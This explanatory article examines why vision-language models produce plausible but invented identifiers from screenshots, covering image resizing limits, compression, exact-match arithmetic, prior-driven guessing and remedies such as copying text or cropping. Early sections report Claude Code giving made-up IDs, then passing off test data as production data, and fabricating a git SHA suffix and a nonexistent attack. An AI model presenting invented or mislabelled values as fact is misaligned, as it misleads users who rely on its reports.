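# Invented identifiers from screenshots: why language models state IDs they cannot read

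## What goes wrong when an assistant reads an ID from a screenshot

An identifier is a string that names one item in a system, such as an order number, a commit hash or a UUID (universally unique identifier, 32 hexadecimal digits in five hyphenated groups), and it is useless if one character is wrong. People often have an identifier only in a screenshot of an error page or a colleague's terminal, so they paste the screenshot into a coding assistant and ask for the text. The assistant runs on a vision-language model (VLM), a language model joined to an image encoder so that it can give text answers about pictures. Sometimes the model returns an invented identifier, a value that has the right length, the right kinds of characters and correctly placed hyphens but appears nowhere in the picture.

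A complaint from around December 2025 appears in Johnson's *Claude Code's Fabricated Information Problem*. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, running the Opus 4.5 model, for specific IDs visible in a screenshot. It gave plausible IDs that, according to Johnson, were completely made up rather than slightly off. After the user objected, Claude Code searched again and presented test data as though it came from the production system. The second error is arguably worse, because a made-up ID usually fails at the first lookup, whereas a test record may well exist somewhere, and someone could draw conclusions about the live system from it.

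There is little evidence for this case. Johnson doesn't name the user, link to a bug report, or reproduce the screenshot or the answer, so a reader can't tell how large the characters were or whether a person could have read them. It is safer to count this as one user's unreplicated report, although Johnson describes a persistent pattern over several sessions.

A Hacker News comment by bcherny, who had access to Claude Code's telemetry, is stronger evidence. He read five transcripts from a user and found that the model had fabricated the suffix of a git SHA (the hash that names a commit), a Stripe API version number and a list of software packages. The model produced no reasoning on the turns with fabrications, and the turns with deep reasoning were correct. The comment mentions no image, so a bad picture is best thought of as just one situation in which models invent identifiers.

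### From picture to text, one token at a time

Suppose someone pastes a screenshot of a failed request and asks for the request ID. If the image exceeds a size limit, the software shrinks it first. The image encoder then divides it into small square patches and turns them into lists of numbers called visual tokens. The words of the question also become tokens, and the language model receives both kinds in one sequence. It uses the whole sequence to compute, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next in the answer. The software picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Each token covers only a few characters of a UUID, so writing out the whole ID takes many rounds.

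Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Glyph*, write the quantity that their model learns as

$$P(r_t \mid I, V, r_{<t})$$

where $r_t$ is the next token of the answer, $I$ the instruction, $V$ the images and $r_{<t}$ everything the model has already written. The image is only one of the things behind the bar. The wording of the question and the model's own earlier output also move the probability of the next digit. And the probabilities add up to one whatever $V$ contains, so some token always comes out. "The last group is too blurred to read" is a possible continuation, but it has to be more probable than another four digits.

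Older software for optical character recognition (OCR), such as Tesseract, turns pictures of text into text by finding characters and recognising them in separate steps, without a general language model. A VLM has no step at which it must isolate the ninth character of a string and identify it. *Glyph* takes advantage of this by rendering long documents as images so that a model can take in more text at once. *Glyph* estimates that *Jane Eyre* comes to about 240,000 text tokens but only about 80,000 visual tokens, so each visual token carries about three text tokens' worth of print, which works well for a novel.

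### Misread or invented

When a model misreads an identifier, it takes most of the characters from the image but gets one or a few wrong. It can also invent a well-formed identifier whose characters it did not read from the image. Anyone who knows the true value can usually tell which happened by counting the characters that match. A UUID with one misread digit matches the original in 31 of 32 places, while a UUID made of random digits in the standard format matches in about three, one because the format fixes that digit and the others by chance.

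A model can also read part of an identifier and invent the rest. Many interfaces show only the first eight characters of a hash, and a model may copy those eight correctly and then add a tail that the screen never displayed. In terms of the formula, the model has read each character to the extent that the image changed that character's probability. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026), a study of VLMs transcribing editions of Ancient Greek, measures something close to this: how much each emitted character depends on the image. Its standard for good reading is to copy whatever glyphs are on the page, even when they spell nonsense. By that standard, a model should copy a random identifier exactly, and any "repair" is an error.

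A system that can't read an image may return nothing, damaged text or confident text, as tests on braille show. *Learning to Read Braille* (2026) counted partial errors, large errors and empty outputs separately. On 215 images of Grade-1 (letter-by-letter) braille, most of the general-purpose VLMs made large errors on between 155 and 211. Many of these errors were fluent text, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave "hello world" for eight unrelated images. Angelina, a program built only to recognise braille, also failed often, but 88 of its results were partial errors and 85 were empty. GPT-6.1 Sol returned nothing for 30 of the images, and for 22 of 44 in the contracted Grade-2 script. An empty output is a crude form of abstention (declining to give a value), and for someone who needs an identifier it is better than a fluent invention. Braille is much harder for these models than a screen font, so the counts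 are weak evidence of how often they fail on screenshots.

A model can also invent an answer when the text is legible. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026) describes a small VLM for cybersecurity screens that, on some unfamiliar layouts, gave nearly the same answer whatever the image, even though the correct answer was on the screen as plain text. Its developers suspect that the model had learned to match a familiar landmark on the screen with a familiar question, but had never learned to read what was in between. When they added the missing pairing of screen and question to the training data, the score on one test rose from 0 to 96%. They had not run the experiment that would settle whether their explanation is right, and the model has fewer than two billion parameters, so the finding may not apply to a large assistant. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model will read a value correctly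 because a person can read it easily.

A model can also read an ID correctly but take it from the wrong place, an error that fits neither term. *VTCBench* (2025), a benchmark in which models search long texts rendered as images, asked for a "special magic number". The correct value was 2026, but the text also contained 2025 as a distractor, and models sometimes returned that instead. In a screenshot of an order table, the equivalent error would be giving the ID from the row above. A lookup of that ID will succeed but return the wrong order.

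These errors are usually called "hallucinations". Anthropic's guide for developers, *Reduce hallucinations*, uses the term for text that is factually incorrect or inconsistent with the given context, which covers both a swapped digit and a wholly fictitious UUID. Some writers prefer "confabulation". In medicine, hallucination is perceiving something that isn't there, while confabulation is filling a gap in memory with made-up detail, without intending to deceive. Confabulation is the closer analogy for an unreadable ID, because the model has a picture but can't read part of it, and fills the gap. However, the word suggests a mind with memories to lose. In *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh*t Up*, the developer therealjhuber uses a plainer word, "fabrication", for Claude's report of an attack that never happened, in which instructions had supposedly been hidden in a file. "Invented"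 also avoids the medical comparison, and an "invented" identifier is the same thing as a "confabulated" one.

### Why an identifier is harder than a sentence

If a smudge covers one letter of "depl_yment failed", only "o" fits, because English is redundant. A model trained on a lot of English will supply the letter without any help from the pixels. But any of sixteen characters could equally well fill a smudged digit in a random hexadecimal string. Identifying the right one takes $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits of information, all of which have to come from the image because the surrounding digits provide none.

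A version 4 UUID, the common random kind, has 32 hexadecimal digits, or 128 bits. The format fixes six of these bits: the thirteenth digit is always 4, and the seventeenth must be 8, 9, a or b. The other 122 bits are random, so knowledge of the application, the user or the English language doesn't help a model guess them. Other identifiers can be easier to guess or check. An order number may begin with the year, and some account numbers end in a check digit that reveals most errors.

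Misread characters are also hard to notice in hexadecimal. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) lists look-alikes for each letter of the Latin alphabet, and a, b, c, d and e each have at least one that is also a hexadecimal digit, such as d for b or e for c. Swapping these characters in a UUID produces another valid UUID, so there is no misspelling for a reader to notice, as there usually would be in prose.

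Several groups have tried to measure how much VLMs rely on context when reading ordinary text by taking the context away. *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026) compares accuracy on normal text with accuracy on text with shuffled characters, and treats the gap as a rough measure of dependence on language. The gap widens as the image gets worse, as one would expect if the model relies more on language when the characters are harder to see. The paper cautions against reading too much into the size of the gap, because shuffled text is also unfamiliar to the model in other ways and is tokenized differently. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) reports a harsher test of DeepSeek-OCR, a model that reads heavily compressed page images. With no help from language, its accuracy fell to about 20%.

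Strengthening a model's language ability can make it worse at reading identifiers. *LinguDistill* (2026) trained a small vision-language model to recover language ability it had lost when it learned to handle images, and compared it with a version trained in the ordinary way. The recovered model read 46 of 50 samples of stylised lettering correctly, against 45 for the ordinary version, but only 39 of 50 random letter strings, against 46. The samples were small and so was the model, but the direction of the results makes sense, because knowing English helps a model read a decorated shop sign but misleads it on a string like "PEAEC".

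Researchers in this area have mostly set identifiers aside. Cheng and colleagues tested *Glyph* on Ruler, a benchmark for long texts, but left out its UUID task because they considered it too hard for VLMs. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time, often put a UUID's characters in the wrong order or replaced them with others. Cheng and colleagues suggest that such strings may be rare in training data or that image encoders may lose the detail, but they don't choose between these explanations. *VTCBench* found that retrieval with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, also got worse as the target went from words to UUIDs and numbers. Both results are from late 2025 and concern text packed densely into images, so they may well overstate the difficulty for a current model reading a clean, enlarged crop.

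Models can read some random strings. An older paper, *Vision language models are blind* (2024), found that all four VLMs it tested could spell out "tHyUiKaRbNqWeOpXcZvM" when the string stood alone on a white canvas. Large, isolated characters can be read with little help from context. When the characters are small, crowded or blurred, a model needs that help, but an identifier provides no context for working out the unclear characters.

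### The exact-match arithmetic

OCR is usually scored by character, but someone who needs an identifier cares about exact match, which requires every character to be right. If a model gets each character right with probability $p$, and errors on different characters are independent, then it gets all $n$ characters right with probability $p^n$. At 99% accuracy per character, the model gets all 32 hex digits of a UUID right with probability $0.99^{32}$, or about 72%. At 99.9%, the probability is about 97%. To get 99 UUIDs in 100 right, the model would need about 99.97% accuracy per character.

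For comparison, Gardella et al. (2026) measured a lowest median error rate of 1.72% of characters on historical documents in *When Low CER is Not Enough*. The first column of figures below uses this rate.

| Identifier | Characters | 98.28% per character | 99% per character | 99.9% per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short commit hash | 7 | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| Order number | 12 | 81% | 89% | 99% |
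| UUID | 32 | 57% | 72% | 97% |
| Full commit hash | 40 | 50% | 67% | 96% |

Measured rates on real identifiers can fall well below this. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026) tested readers on 2,506 photographs of data-centre hardware. The output contained the item's identifier 41.7% of the time for the VLM Qwen3.5, 37.6% for the VLM Gemma 3, and 38.5% for a plain OCR program. Labels on old equipment are harder to read than a screenshot, but the VLMs scored close to the OCR program even though a VLM's advantage on prose can look much larger.

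The arithmetic treats character errors as independent, but they cluster because blur, small type and compression affect a whole string at once. Imagine two models that both get 99% of characters right across many screenshots. The first makes errors at random. It gets about 28% of UUIDs wrong, and roughly 85% of those have only one wrong digit. The second reads 99 of every 100 screenshots perfectly but can't read anything in the remaining one, so it invents a plausible string of digits. It gets only about 1% of UUIDs wrong, but all of those are invented. Both models have the same per-character accuracy, and a user who sees only one answer can't tell which kind of model produced it.

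## What the model receives, and how to send it a readable value

A screenshot that is sharp on the user's monitor may reach the model as a much smaller, blurrier copy. Every visual token costs money and takes computing time, so providers limit how many an image may use and usually shrink any image that exceeds the limit. The limits are public, so anyone can work out how many pixels of each character reach the model.

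A full-screen screenshot of a 4K monitor measures 3840×2160 pixels. If a terminal window on that monitor shows a UUID in 14-pixel monospaced type, each character is about 8.4 pixels wide, so the UUID's 36 characters (32 digits and four hyphens) span about 302 pixels, or 8% of the screenshot's width. The type is small, but a person can read it. With the monitor set to 200% scaling, the same text would be twice as wide and twice as tall in the screenshot.

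### Claude's two limits

Claude divides an image into patches of 28×28 pixels, and each patch becomes one visual token. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, gives the cost of an image of width $w$ and height $h$ as

$$\lceil w/28 \rceil \times \lceil h/28 \rceil$$

visual tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. Models from Claude 4.7 on accept up to 2,576 pixels on the longer side and up to 4,784 visual tokens. All other Claude models accept 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens, which Anthropic calls the standard tier. If an image breaks either limit, Claude shrinks it to the largest size that satisfies both and keeps its proportions.

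The token limit usually determines the final size. On the standard tier, the largest version of the 4K screenshot that fits is 1456×819, which takes 52 × 30 = 1,560 tokens. Scaling it only to the edge limit would give 1568×882, which exceeds the token limit at 56 × 32 = 1,792 tokens. An image can shrink even when both sides are below the edge limit. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of a scanned A4 page of 1075×1520 pixels, which would take 2,145 tokens, so Claude reduces it to 924×1307.

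At 1456×819, the screenshot has 14% of its original pixel count. Each character of the UUID is now 8.4 × 1456/3840 ≈ 3.2 pixels wide, including the gap before the next one, whereas old dot-matrix displays commonly drew each character on a grid five dots wide and seven high. A patch is square and spans almost nine characters. If the terminal's lines were 20 pixels apart in the original, a patch also covers between three and four lines, so a single visual token may have to represent about thirty characters.

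On models 4.7 and later, the same screenshot becomes 2576×1449. A character is about 5.6 pixels wide, and a patch spans five characters and about two lines. This is a large improvement but still well short of the original.

None of this gives a sharp threshold below which reading fails. Shrinking turns black and white edges into shades of grey, which preserve some information about the strokes, and an image encoder also passes information between neighbouring patches. But the limits might explain the invented IDs in Johnson's complaint, though this is only a guess. Opus 4.5 is a standard-tier model, so it would have received any full 4K screenshot at about a seventh of its original pixel count.

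Text in a smaller screenshot can be more readable to the model than text in a larger one. A full-screen capture from a 1920×1080 monitor also shrinks to 1456×819 on the standard tier, but its characters end up 6.4 pixels wide, twice as wide as those from the 4K monitor. On the newer models it doesn't shrink. Someone with a 4K monitor gets much the same benefit by capturing only the terminal window.

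By default, the API doesn't report when it resizes an image. If a developer sets `oversized_image` to `error` on an image, the API instead rejects the image if it is too large and reports the largest size that would fit. The check covers only Anthropic's own resizing, so it can't detect whether another program had already shrunk the picture. It also isn't available for PDF pages, because Anthropic's servers turn those into images at a size the developer doesn't control. Pasting a screenshot into a PDF is therefore a poor way to keep it sharp.

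### OpenAI's detail settings and Gemini's token budgets

OpenAI's recent models use patches of 32×32 pixels, and a parameter called `detail` controls how far the API shrinks an image beforehand. OpenAI's *Images and vision* lists four values. For GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, they work as follows:

- `low` fits the image within 512×512 pixels.
- `high` allows up to 2,500 patches.
- `original` keeps the image's dimensions unless a side exceeds 65,535 pixels.
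- `auto`, which applies when the developer sets nothing, sizes the image in the same way as `original`.

The 4K screenshot needs 120 × 68 = 8,160 patches, so by default GPT-6 Astra gets all of it, with 3.8 characters to a patch. Under `high` the API has to shrink it. An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Images and vision* has the formula for the first step:

$$\sqrt{\frac{32^2 \times 2500}{3840 \times 2160}} = \frac{5}{9} \approx 0.556$$

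This would make the picture 2133×1200 pixels. Partly filled patches count as whole ones, so that size needs 67 × 38 = 2,546 patches, slightly over budget. The second step shrinks the picture a little further, to about 2104×1184, where a character is 4.6 pixels wide and a patch spans seven characters. Under `low`, the entire UUID is only 40 pixels wide, little more than one patch, and no model could read it.

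Models can handle the same request differently. GPT-5.5 and the GPT-5.6 models also treat `auto` as `original`, but GPT-5.4 treats it as `high`, which on that model reduces the 4K screenshot to 2048×1152. GPT-5.2 doesn't offer `original`. On GPT-5.4, `low` can use more tokens than `high`, so the names don't reliably indicate token use. A developer who needs the model to read identifiers should set `original` explicitly and check that the model supports it.

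The API also rejects any image that still needs more than 30,000 patches after resizing, which would include a full 8K screenshot (240 × 135 = 32,400 patches). This is inconvenient, but the developer at least knows that something is wrong. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6000×6000 image that the API rejects for GPT-5.6 at `original` but accepts at `high`, where it uses 2,500 patches. OpenAI recommends that switch only for tasks that don't need the original resolution. Reading an identifier usually needs it. The switch would shrink each side of the image to 1,600 pixels, so a character 8.4 pixels wide would end up just over 2 pixels wide.

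Google instead sets a token budget per image. *Media resolution* lists about 280 tokens for `low`, 560 for `medium`, 1,120 for `high` and 2,240 for `ultra_high` on Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models. The default is 1,120. The guide doesn't state a patch size or the dimensions after resizing, so only a rough comparison is possible. If 1,120 tokens divide the 4K screenshot evenly, each covers about 86×86 original pixels, a width of about ten UUID characters. At `ultra_high`, the width would be about seven characters.

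| Model and setting | 4K screenshot becomes | Width of a character | Characters across one patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, standard tier | 1456×819 | 3.2 px | 8.8 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2576×1449 | 5.6 px | 5.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, `low` | 512×288 | 1.1 px | 29 |
| GPT-6 Astra, `high` | 2104×1184 | 4.6 px | 7.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, `original` or `auto` | 3840×2160 | 8.4 px | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4, `auto` | 2048×1152 | 4.5 px | 7.1 |
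| Gemini 3 and 4, default | not stated | not stated | about 10 |
| Gemini 3 and 4, `ultra_high` | not stated | not stated | about 7 |

The last column helps compare settings of a single model, but it doesn't rank how well different models read. Their encoders differ, and one company's visual token may hold more detail than another's.

### Coding tools that shrink the picture first

These rules apply to an image that reaches the provider intact. Many people paste screenshots into a coding tool, which may shrink them before the provider's own limits apply.

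Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, shrinks attached images to a maximum size. In *The Chat is compressing image attachments*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user asked why the assistant kept working from a low-resolution version of his image. A reply that appears to come from Cursor's staff confirmed the resizing, and said that users can't turn it off and that the interface doesn't make it clear. Saving the image in the project folder and asking the assistant to open it doesn't help, because Cursor applies the same limit there.

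Another user in the thread measured a full-page capture that was about 3066×28800 pixels when sent and roughly 276×2600 when it reached the model. The cap on the long side had reduced the width to 9% of the original, so a UUID in 14-pixel type would have ended up about 27 pixels wide. The user was also promoting a product that addresses the problem, but the staff reply accepted the explanation, and any cap on the longer side would shrink the width in proportion.

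Claude Code also shrinks pasted images, a change Anthropic introduced in version 2.1.126 after images larger than 2,000 pixels had been breaking sessions. If the screenshot is shrunk to 2,000 pixels on its longer side, each character of the UUID is 4.4 pixels wide, whereas a newer Claude model could have received it at 5.6 pixels. For a standard-tier model, the image would then be shrunk again, to 1456×819.

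Long sessions are the reason for this kind of cap. The Claude API applies a stricter size limit when a request contains more than 20 images, and screenshots from earlier turns count towards the 20. Zeyliger, in *shelley*, a change to another coding agent, describes conversations that got stuck because one image exceeded the limit, then 2,000 pixels. His fix shrinks large images and browser screenshots and adds a note that the tool has resized them. The note is a good idea because it gives the model a reason to doubt small text. Anthropic's guide now advises keeping each side within 3,000 pixels for requests with more than 20 images, so a tool that still caps images at 2,000 may be stricter than necessary.

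By contrast, Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, has moved toward full-resolution images. *Working with Images in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that version 0.115.0 replaced compressed previews with full-resolution inspection. The code suggests a more limited change. A commit in *Agent IDE*, a fork of Codex, keeps the old resizing unless a feature flag is on and the model is recent enough. Under another commit, *Let models opt into original image detail (#14175)*, the model must request full resolution, and can do so only if the image tool offers a `detail` option. Codex users therefore can't assume that the model received the full-resolution image, although the session log may show whether it requested one.

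### What JPEG does to small type

JPEG compression, like shrinking, can make a digit unreadable. The format was designed for photographs. It cuts a picture into blocks of 8×8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and stores the finest patterns only roughly. This does little visible harm to a face, but the hard edges of a letter depend on the finest patterns, so grey ripples appear around the strokes. In the 4K example a character is about as wide as one block, and the difference between "8" and "b" may be only a few pixels. Many programs also store colour at half the resolution, which does more harm to red or green text in a terminal.

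Anthropic's *Vision* guide warns that heavy JPEG compression can make text hard to read, particularly after several rounds. A messaging app may compress a colleague's screenshot, and the coding tool may then compress it again, sometimes lowering the quality step by step until the file is small enough. The commit in *Agent IDE* instructs the model to prefer JPEG at 85% quality when it passes on an image, unless the task requires a lossless format. That may be harmless for checking a page layout. But neither Anthropic nor the Codex code gives an error rate for identifiers at any quality setting, so the safe choice for a screenshot of text is PNG, which keeps every pixel as it was, though converting a JPEG to PNG doesn't restore detail already lost.

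### Send text if there is any

The best remedy is to send the identifier as text instead of a screenshot. If it is still on the user's screen, copying it takes a few seconds and preserves every character. The text also uses a few dozen tokens at most, while the image uses thousands. In the Cursor thread, a staff member gives the same advice for logs, terminal output and code.

If the value isn't selectable, the user can often get it from the system that issued it. A commit hash is in the output of `git log`, and a request ID is usually in the server's logs, where the time and address in the screenshot help find the right entry. A user can ask a coding assistant with terminal access to run these searches instead of reading the image. The search requires permission to query the system, and it fails if the system has deleted the record. It can also return the wrong value if several entries match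 the description.

When an interface shortens a hash, selecting the text copies only the shortened version. A "copy" button beside the value normally copies the full hash.

The next best option is to read the text from the browser or operating system instead of the screenshot. A browser holds a page's text in memory, and both browsers and operating systems provide an accessibility tree, a structured list of the buttons, labels and text on the screen that screen readers use. An assistant connected to the browser can search the page's text or the accessibility tree for the UUID. The screenshot's resolution then doesn't matter, and the page's text often contains the full value even when the layout cuts it off on screen.

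This needs a tool with access to the live page, and a large page may take up many tokens unless the tool returns only the relevant part. It fails when the text exists only as pixels, as in a remote desktop session, a video call or an application that draws its own letters. The page may also have changed since someone took the screenshot. And the tree may contain hundreds of off-screen rows, so the assistant has to find the right row as well as copy the right characters.

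### Crop, then enlarge

If the user has only a screenshot, they should crop it to the identifier. The resizing limits apply to the whole image, so anything else in it leaves fewer pixels for the identifier. The crop has to come from the original file. If a chat program has already reduced the screenshot to 1456×819, the characters in a crop of that copy are still 3.2 pixels wide.

The smallest useful crop of the UUID would be about 320×24 pixels. Anthropic's current guide warns that Claude might hallucinate or make mistakes on very small images under 200 pixels, and an older version applied the warning to any edge. At 24 pixels tall, the crop is well below that threshold. Anthropic also advises against cropping out important context just to enlarge the text. In a table of orders, for example, the column heading and customer name show which ID is the right one.

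A crop of 480×200 pixels has room for the UUID, its label and several lines around it. Tripling its width and height gives a 1440×600 image, which fits within both of Claude's limits at 52 × 22 = 1,144 visual tokens. Each character is then 25 pixels wide, nearly a full patch. At Anthropic's listed price for Claude Opus 5.5, $4 per million input tokens, the enlarged crop costs about half a cent, compared with about two cents for the less readable full 4K screenshot. Making the crop takes the user a little time and requires knowing where the identifier is.

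Enlarging the image spreads the same strokes over more patches, which gives the encoder more tokens to represent each character. OpenAI recommends it for small text, and the result in *Vision language models are blind* on large, isolated characters gives this some support. But enlarging adds no information, so it can't separate the two halves of an "8" if shrinking or compression had already merged them when the file was saved. AI upscalers are a bad choice because they fill in missing detail with plausible strokes, which can produce a sharp but wrong digit, and that is worse than a blurred one. Ordinary resizing in an image editor is enough.

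A quick test is to open the exact file the assistant will receive and zoom in. If a person can't tell the digits apart at any magnification, nobody should trust a model's reading of them. Even if a person can read the digits, the model may still misread them.

If the user doesn't know where the identifier is, cutting the screenshot into pieces works too. Four quarters of 1920×1080 pixels reach the newer Claude models without shrinking, at 2,691 tokens each. The total of 10,764 is a little over twice the 4,784 tokens for the shrunken whole. Users in the Cursor thread recommend the same for long page captures and suggest overlapping the pieces so that cuts don't split elements. For a UUID, the overlap should be wider than the UUID. The users also warn that page headers that stay in place during scrolling appear in every piece, which can confuse the model about what is on the screen.

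### Ask for more detail, or let the model zoom

If cropping isn't practical, as in an automated system that handles thousands of different screens, the developer can raise the resolution. OpenAI's setting for this is `original`, which the company recommends for OCR, and Gemini's is `ultra_high`. Claude has no such setting, so the developer has to choose a model from 4.7 on. OpenAI bills 1.2 tokens per patch, so the 4K screenshot on GPT-6 Astra uses 9,792 billable tokens at `original`, compared with about 2,931 at `high`.

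Larger images can make a model's answers less stable. Roboflow's *GPT 5.6 Sol is the best "vision" model OpenAI ever released* tested how well that model draws boxes around objects and found some boxes in seemingly random places. Roboflow, which sells computer-vision tools, reports that OpenAI confirmed the model becomes less stable on images of around 2,000×2,000 pixels or more, especially at low reasoning effort. Locating objects is a different task from reading text, but the finding is still a reason to prefer a crop, which makes the characters larger without making the image large.

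The clearest published measurement of the effect of detail settings comes from OpenRouter, which sells access to many providers' models. In *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs*, Pola ran five models on 1,730 multiple-choice questions about images, once at `low` and once at `auto`.

| Model | Correct at `low` | Correct at `auto` |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40.1% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.1% | 55.8% |
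| GPT-5.5 | 65.2% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.5% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 80.1% |

Every model did better with the clearer image. The OpenAI models gained most, probably because their `low` setting shrinks images to fit within 512×512 pixels, while Gemini's uses more tokens. GPT-5.5 used 1.6 times as many reasoning tokens at `low` as it did with the clearer image, which raised the total cost from 4.5 to 5.1 cents a question. Despite the extra reasoning, it scored 13.8 points lower at `low`.

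These figures are only indirect evidence about identifiers. Each question had ten possible answers, so a model could often choose correctly from a partial view, but it must read every character of an identifier. The test also compared the lowest setting with the default, so it is of little help to a developer deciding between `high` and `original`. According to Google's guide, PDFs of standard documents rarely gain from settings above `medium`, but most of their text is prose, where a model can use context to infer what it can't read clearly. For identifiers, a developer would do better to run a small test with known values in the application's typeface and text size.

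A model can also do the cropping. In OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding*, the model gets a scanned police form and a tool for running Python code. The prompt asks for the positions of two licence plate numbers and tells the model to crop or zoom if it needs to. For developers who don't want to give a model a code tool, the guide describes a procedure with three steps:

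1. The model returns the position of the field as a box.
2. The developer's own program cuts that box out of the original image.
3. The model reads the crop in a new request with a shorter prompt.

OpenAI describes cropping with code as often more reliable than a single look, but gives only worked examples and no error rates.

The box needs a generous margin. The guide's coordinates run from 0 to 999, so on a 4K screenshot one step is nearly 4 pixels across and about 2 pixels down. Its sample program expands the box on each side by 18% of the box's width or height. For the UUID, that adds an ample 54 pixels at either end, but only about 2.5 pixels above and below a line 14 pixels tall. A vertical error of two steps would cut through the digits. A fixed margin of about 50 pixels is safer for a single line of text.

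Claude requires an extra step because its coordinates refer to the resized image. A program has to multiply them by 3840/1456 ≈ 2.64 on the standard tier, or by about 1.49 on the newer models, before it crops the box from the original. If the factor is wrong, the program will crop the wrong part of the screen, and the next request may return an ID from a different row.

Letting the model zoom takes at least one more round, which adds delay and uses more tokens. It fails if the identifier is too small in the first view for the model to find, if the model answers without using the tool, or if the tool only has the shrunken copy. Which copy the tool has is worth checking in any coding assistant. In Cursor, for example, a script that crops the file on disk and saves the result as a new image should get around the size limit, because the crop no longer exceeds it.

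The last resort is pipeline OCR, which tends to copy text character by character instead of completing it. Programs such as Tesseract are free and run on the user's own computer, so the screenshot doesn't have to be sent to another company. They work better on an enlarged crop than on the whole screen, and they confuse similar characters when the type is small or the background is dark. Since OCR did about as badly as the VLMs on *E-Waste-Bench*, its main use is as a second reading of the same crop. Where its output differs from the model's, the user knows which characters to check and can look up the value in the system that issued it.

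## How an unreadable character becomes a plausible one

When a character is too small or blurred to read, the model's answer depends on what remains of it in the picture and on what the model expects to find there. Bayes' theorem describes how an ideal reader would combine the two. Let $c$ be a candidate character, $v$ the pixels where the character stands, and $x$ the context, meaning everything else available: the question, the legible text nearby and the answer so far. Then

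$$P(c \mid v, x) \propto P(v \mid c) \times P(c \mid x)$$

The factor $P(v \mid c)$, the fit, is how likely these pixels would be if the character were $c$. The factor $P(c \mid x)$, the expectation or language prior, is how likely $c$ is at this spot before the reader looks at the pixels. Each candidate's probability is the product of its two factors, scaled so that the probabilities of all candidates add up to one.

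A VLM produces one set of probabilities for the next token, without calculating the two factors separately. Training pushes those probabilities towards what usually follows in the training data, given the picture and the text so far. A perfect predictor of that data would follow Bayes' theorem, so the formula is a reasonable first approximation to what the model does, though a real model can weigh either factor too heavily.

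### A blurred letter and a blurred digit

Suppose a screenshot contains the word "server", with the second letter blurred into a small round shape. The numbers in this table are made up to show the calculation.

| Candidate | Fit to the pixels | Expectation | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | 0.4 | 0.990 | 0.3960 | 99.2% |
| c | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.6% |
| o | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.1% |

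The pixels slightly favour "c", but "e" wins easily and is correct. Expectation repairs most damage to ordinary prose in this way.

The same calculation gives the wrong answer if the screen really shows "scrver", perhaps because a programmer mistyped a variable name. Even if the letter is sharp enough that the pixels favour "c" over "e" by 99 to 1, expectation still favours "e" by 198 to 1. "E" therefore comes out twice as probable as "c", and the model "corrects" a legible letter.

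When a random hexadecimal digit is so blurred that all sixteen values fit the pixels equally well, and the context doesn't favour any of them, each value has a probability of 1/16. The model is therefore right one time in sixteen whether it always answers 7, prefers certain digits, or picks at random.

Often the picture narrows the choice without settling it. If a smudge could be 8 or b but nothing else, a guess is right half the time. The chances fall quickly as more digits become unclear:

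| Unclear digits | All 16 values fit | Two values fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 2 |
| 4 | 1 in 65,536 | 1 in 16 |
| 12 (the last group of a UUID) | 1 in 281 trillion | 1 in 4,096 |

Knowing the format can sometimes settle an ambiguous character. *Improving OCR Accuracy Through Multi-Classifier Verification of Visually Similar Characters* (2026) catalogued the mistakes of several OCR programs. The most common was reading a capital I as 1, l or a vertical bar, and the most frequent confusions among letters and digits were S/5, Z/2, B/8 and g/q. Hexadecimal doesn't use S or Z, so in a hexadecimal string an S-like character must be a 5 and a Z-like one a 2. Of these pairs, only B/8 stays ambiguous. If an order number can contain any letter or digit, its format doesn't resolve any of them.

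### Why the result still looks like an ID

A model can predict much of a UUID's format without reading the image. A hyphen follows the first eight hexadecimal digits, and the other three hyphens, the total length and the 4 in a version 4 UUID are also fixed. Many services also start their identifiers with a fixed prefix, such as `req_` for a request, and a model trained on a lot of code will have seen the common ones.

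The model can get the identifier's format right from expectation alone, but it has to read the random digits from the picture. If it can't read them, it fills the correct format with guesses. A person glancing at the answer can check that it has five groups of the right lengths and only hexadecimal characters. The model would get all of this right even if it hadn't read a single digit, so a correct format is almost no evidence that it read the identifier correctly.

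The git SHA suffix that bcherny found in a Claude Code transcript did not come from an image, as far as his comment shows. In the formula, the fit is then equal for every candidate, so expectation alone determines the answer. The "hello world" that GPT-5.6 Sol gave for eight braille images looks like the same effect in prose, since few phrases are more common in text about computers. A reader might well question "hello world" but would not notice `9c41`.

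A question mark or the word "illegible" would represent a smudge more accurately than any digit, but neither appears often in the middle of a UUID, so the model assigns both a low prior probability. Training also rewards guessing, which is another reason models don't write them.

### Longer tokens and earlier guesses

The calculation so far treats characters one at a time, but a model writes tokens, which may each cover two or more characters. This might add to the error, though that is an inference that none of the studies below tested on hexadecimal strings. A model's vocabulary probably has single tokens for only some of the 4,096 possible groups of three hexadecimal digits, mostly those that are common in text. Programmers also like hexadecimal strings that spell words, such as `cafe`, `face` and `dead`. If the screen shows `cefe` and the second character is slightly blurred, the model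 may write `cafe` for the same reason that it turns "scrver" into "server".

Something similar happens with letters. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* includes a sample of DeepSeek-OCR reading random letters, in which `qUtjpy` became `u'qtippy` and `pWxZCks` became `piwZckus`. The model added vowels that weren't on the page, which made the output easier to pronounce than the input, though still not English. It also changed the number of characters, which would at least be easy to detect in an identifier.

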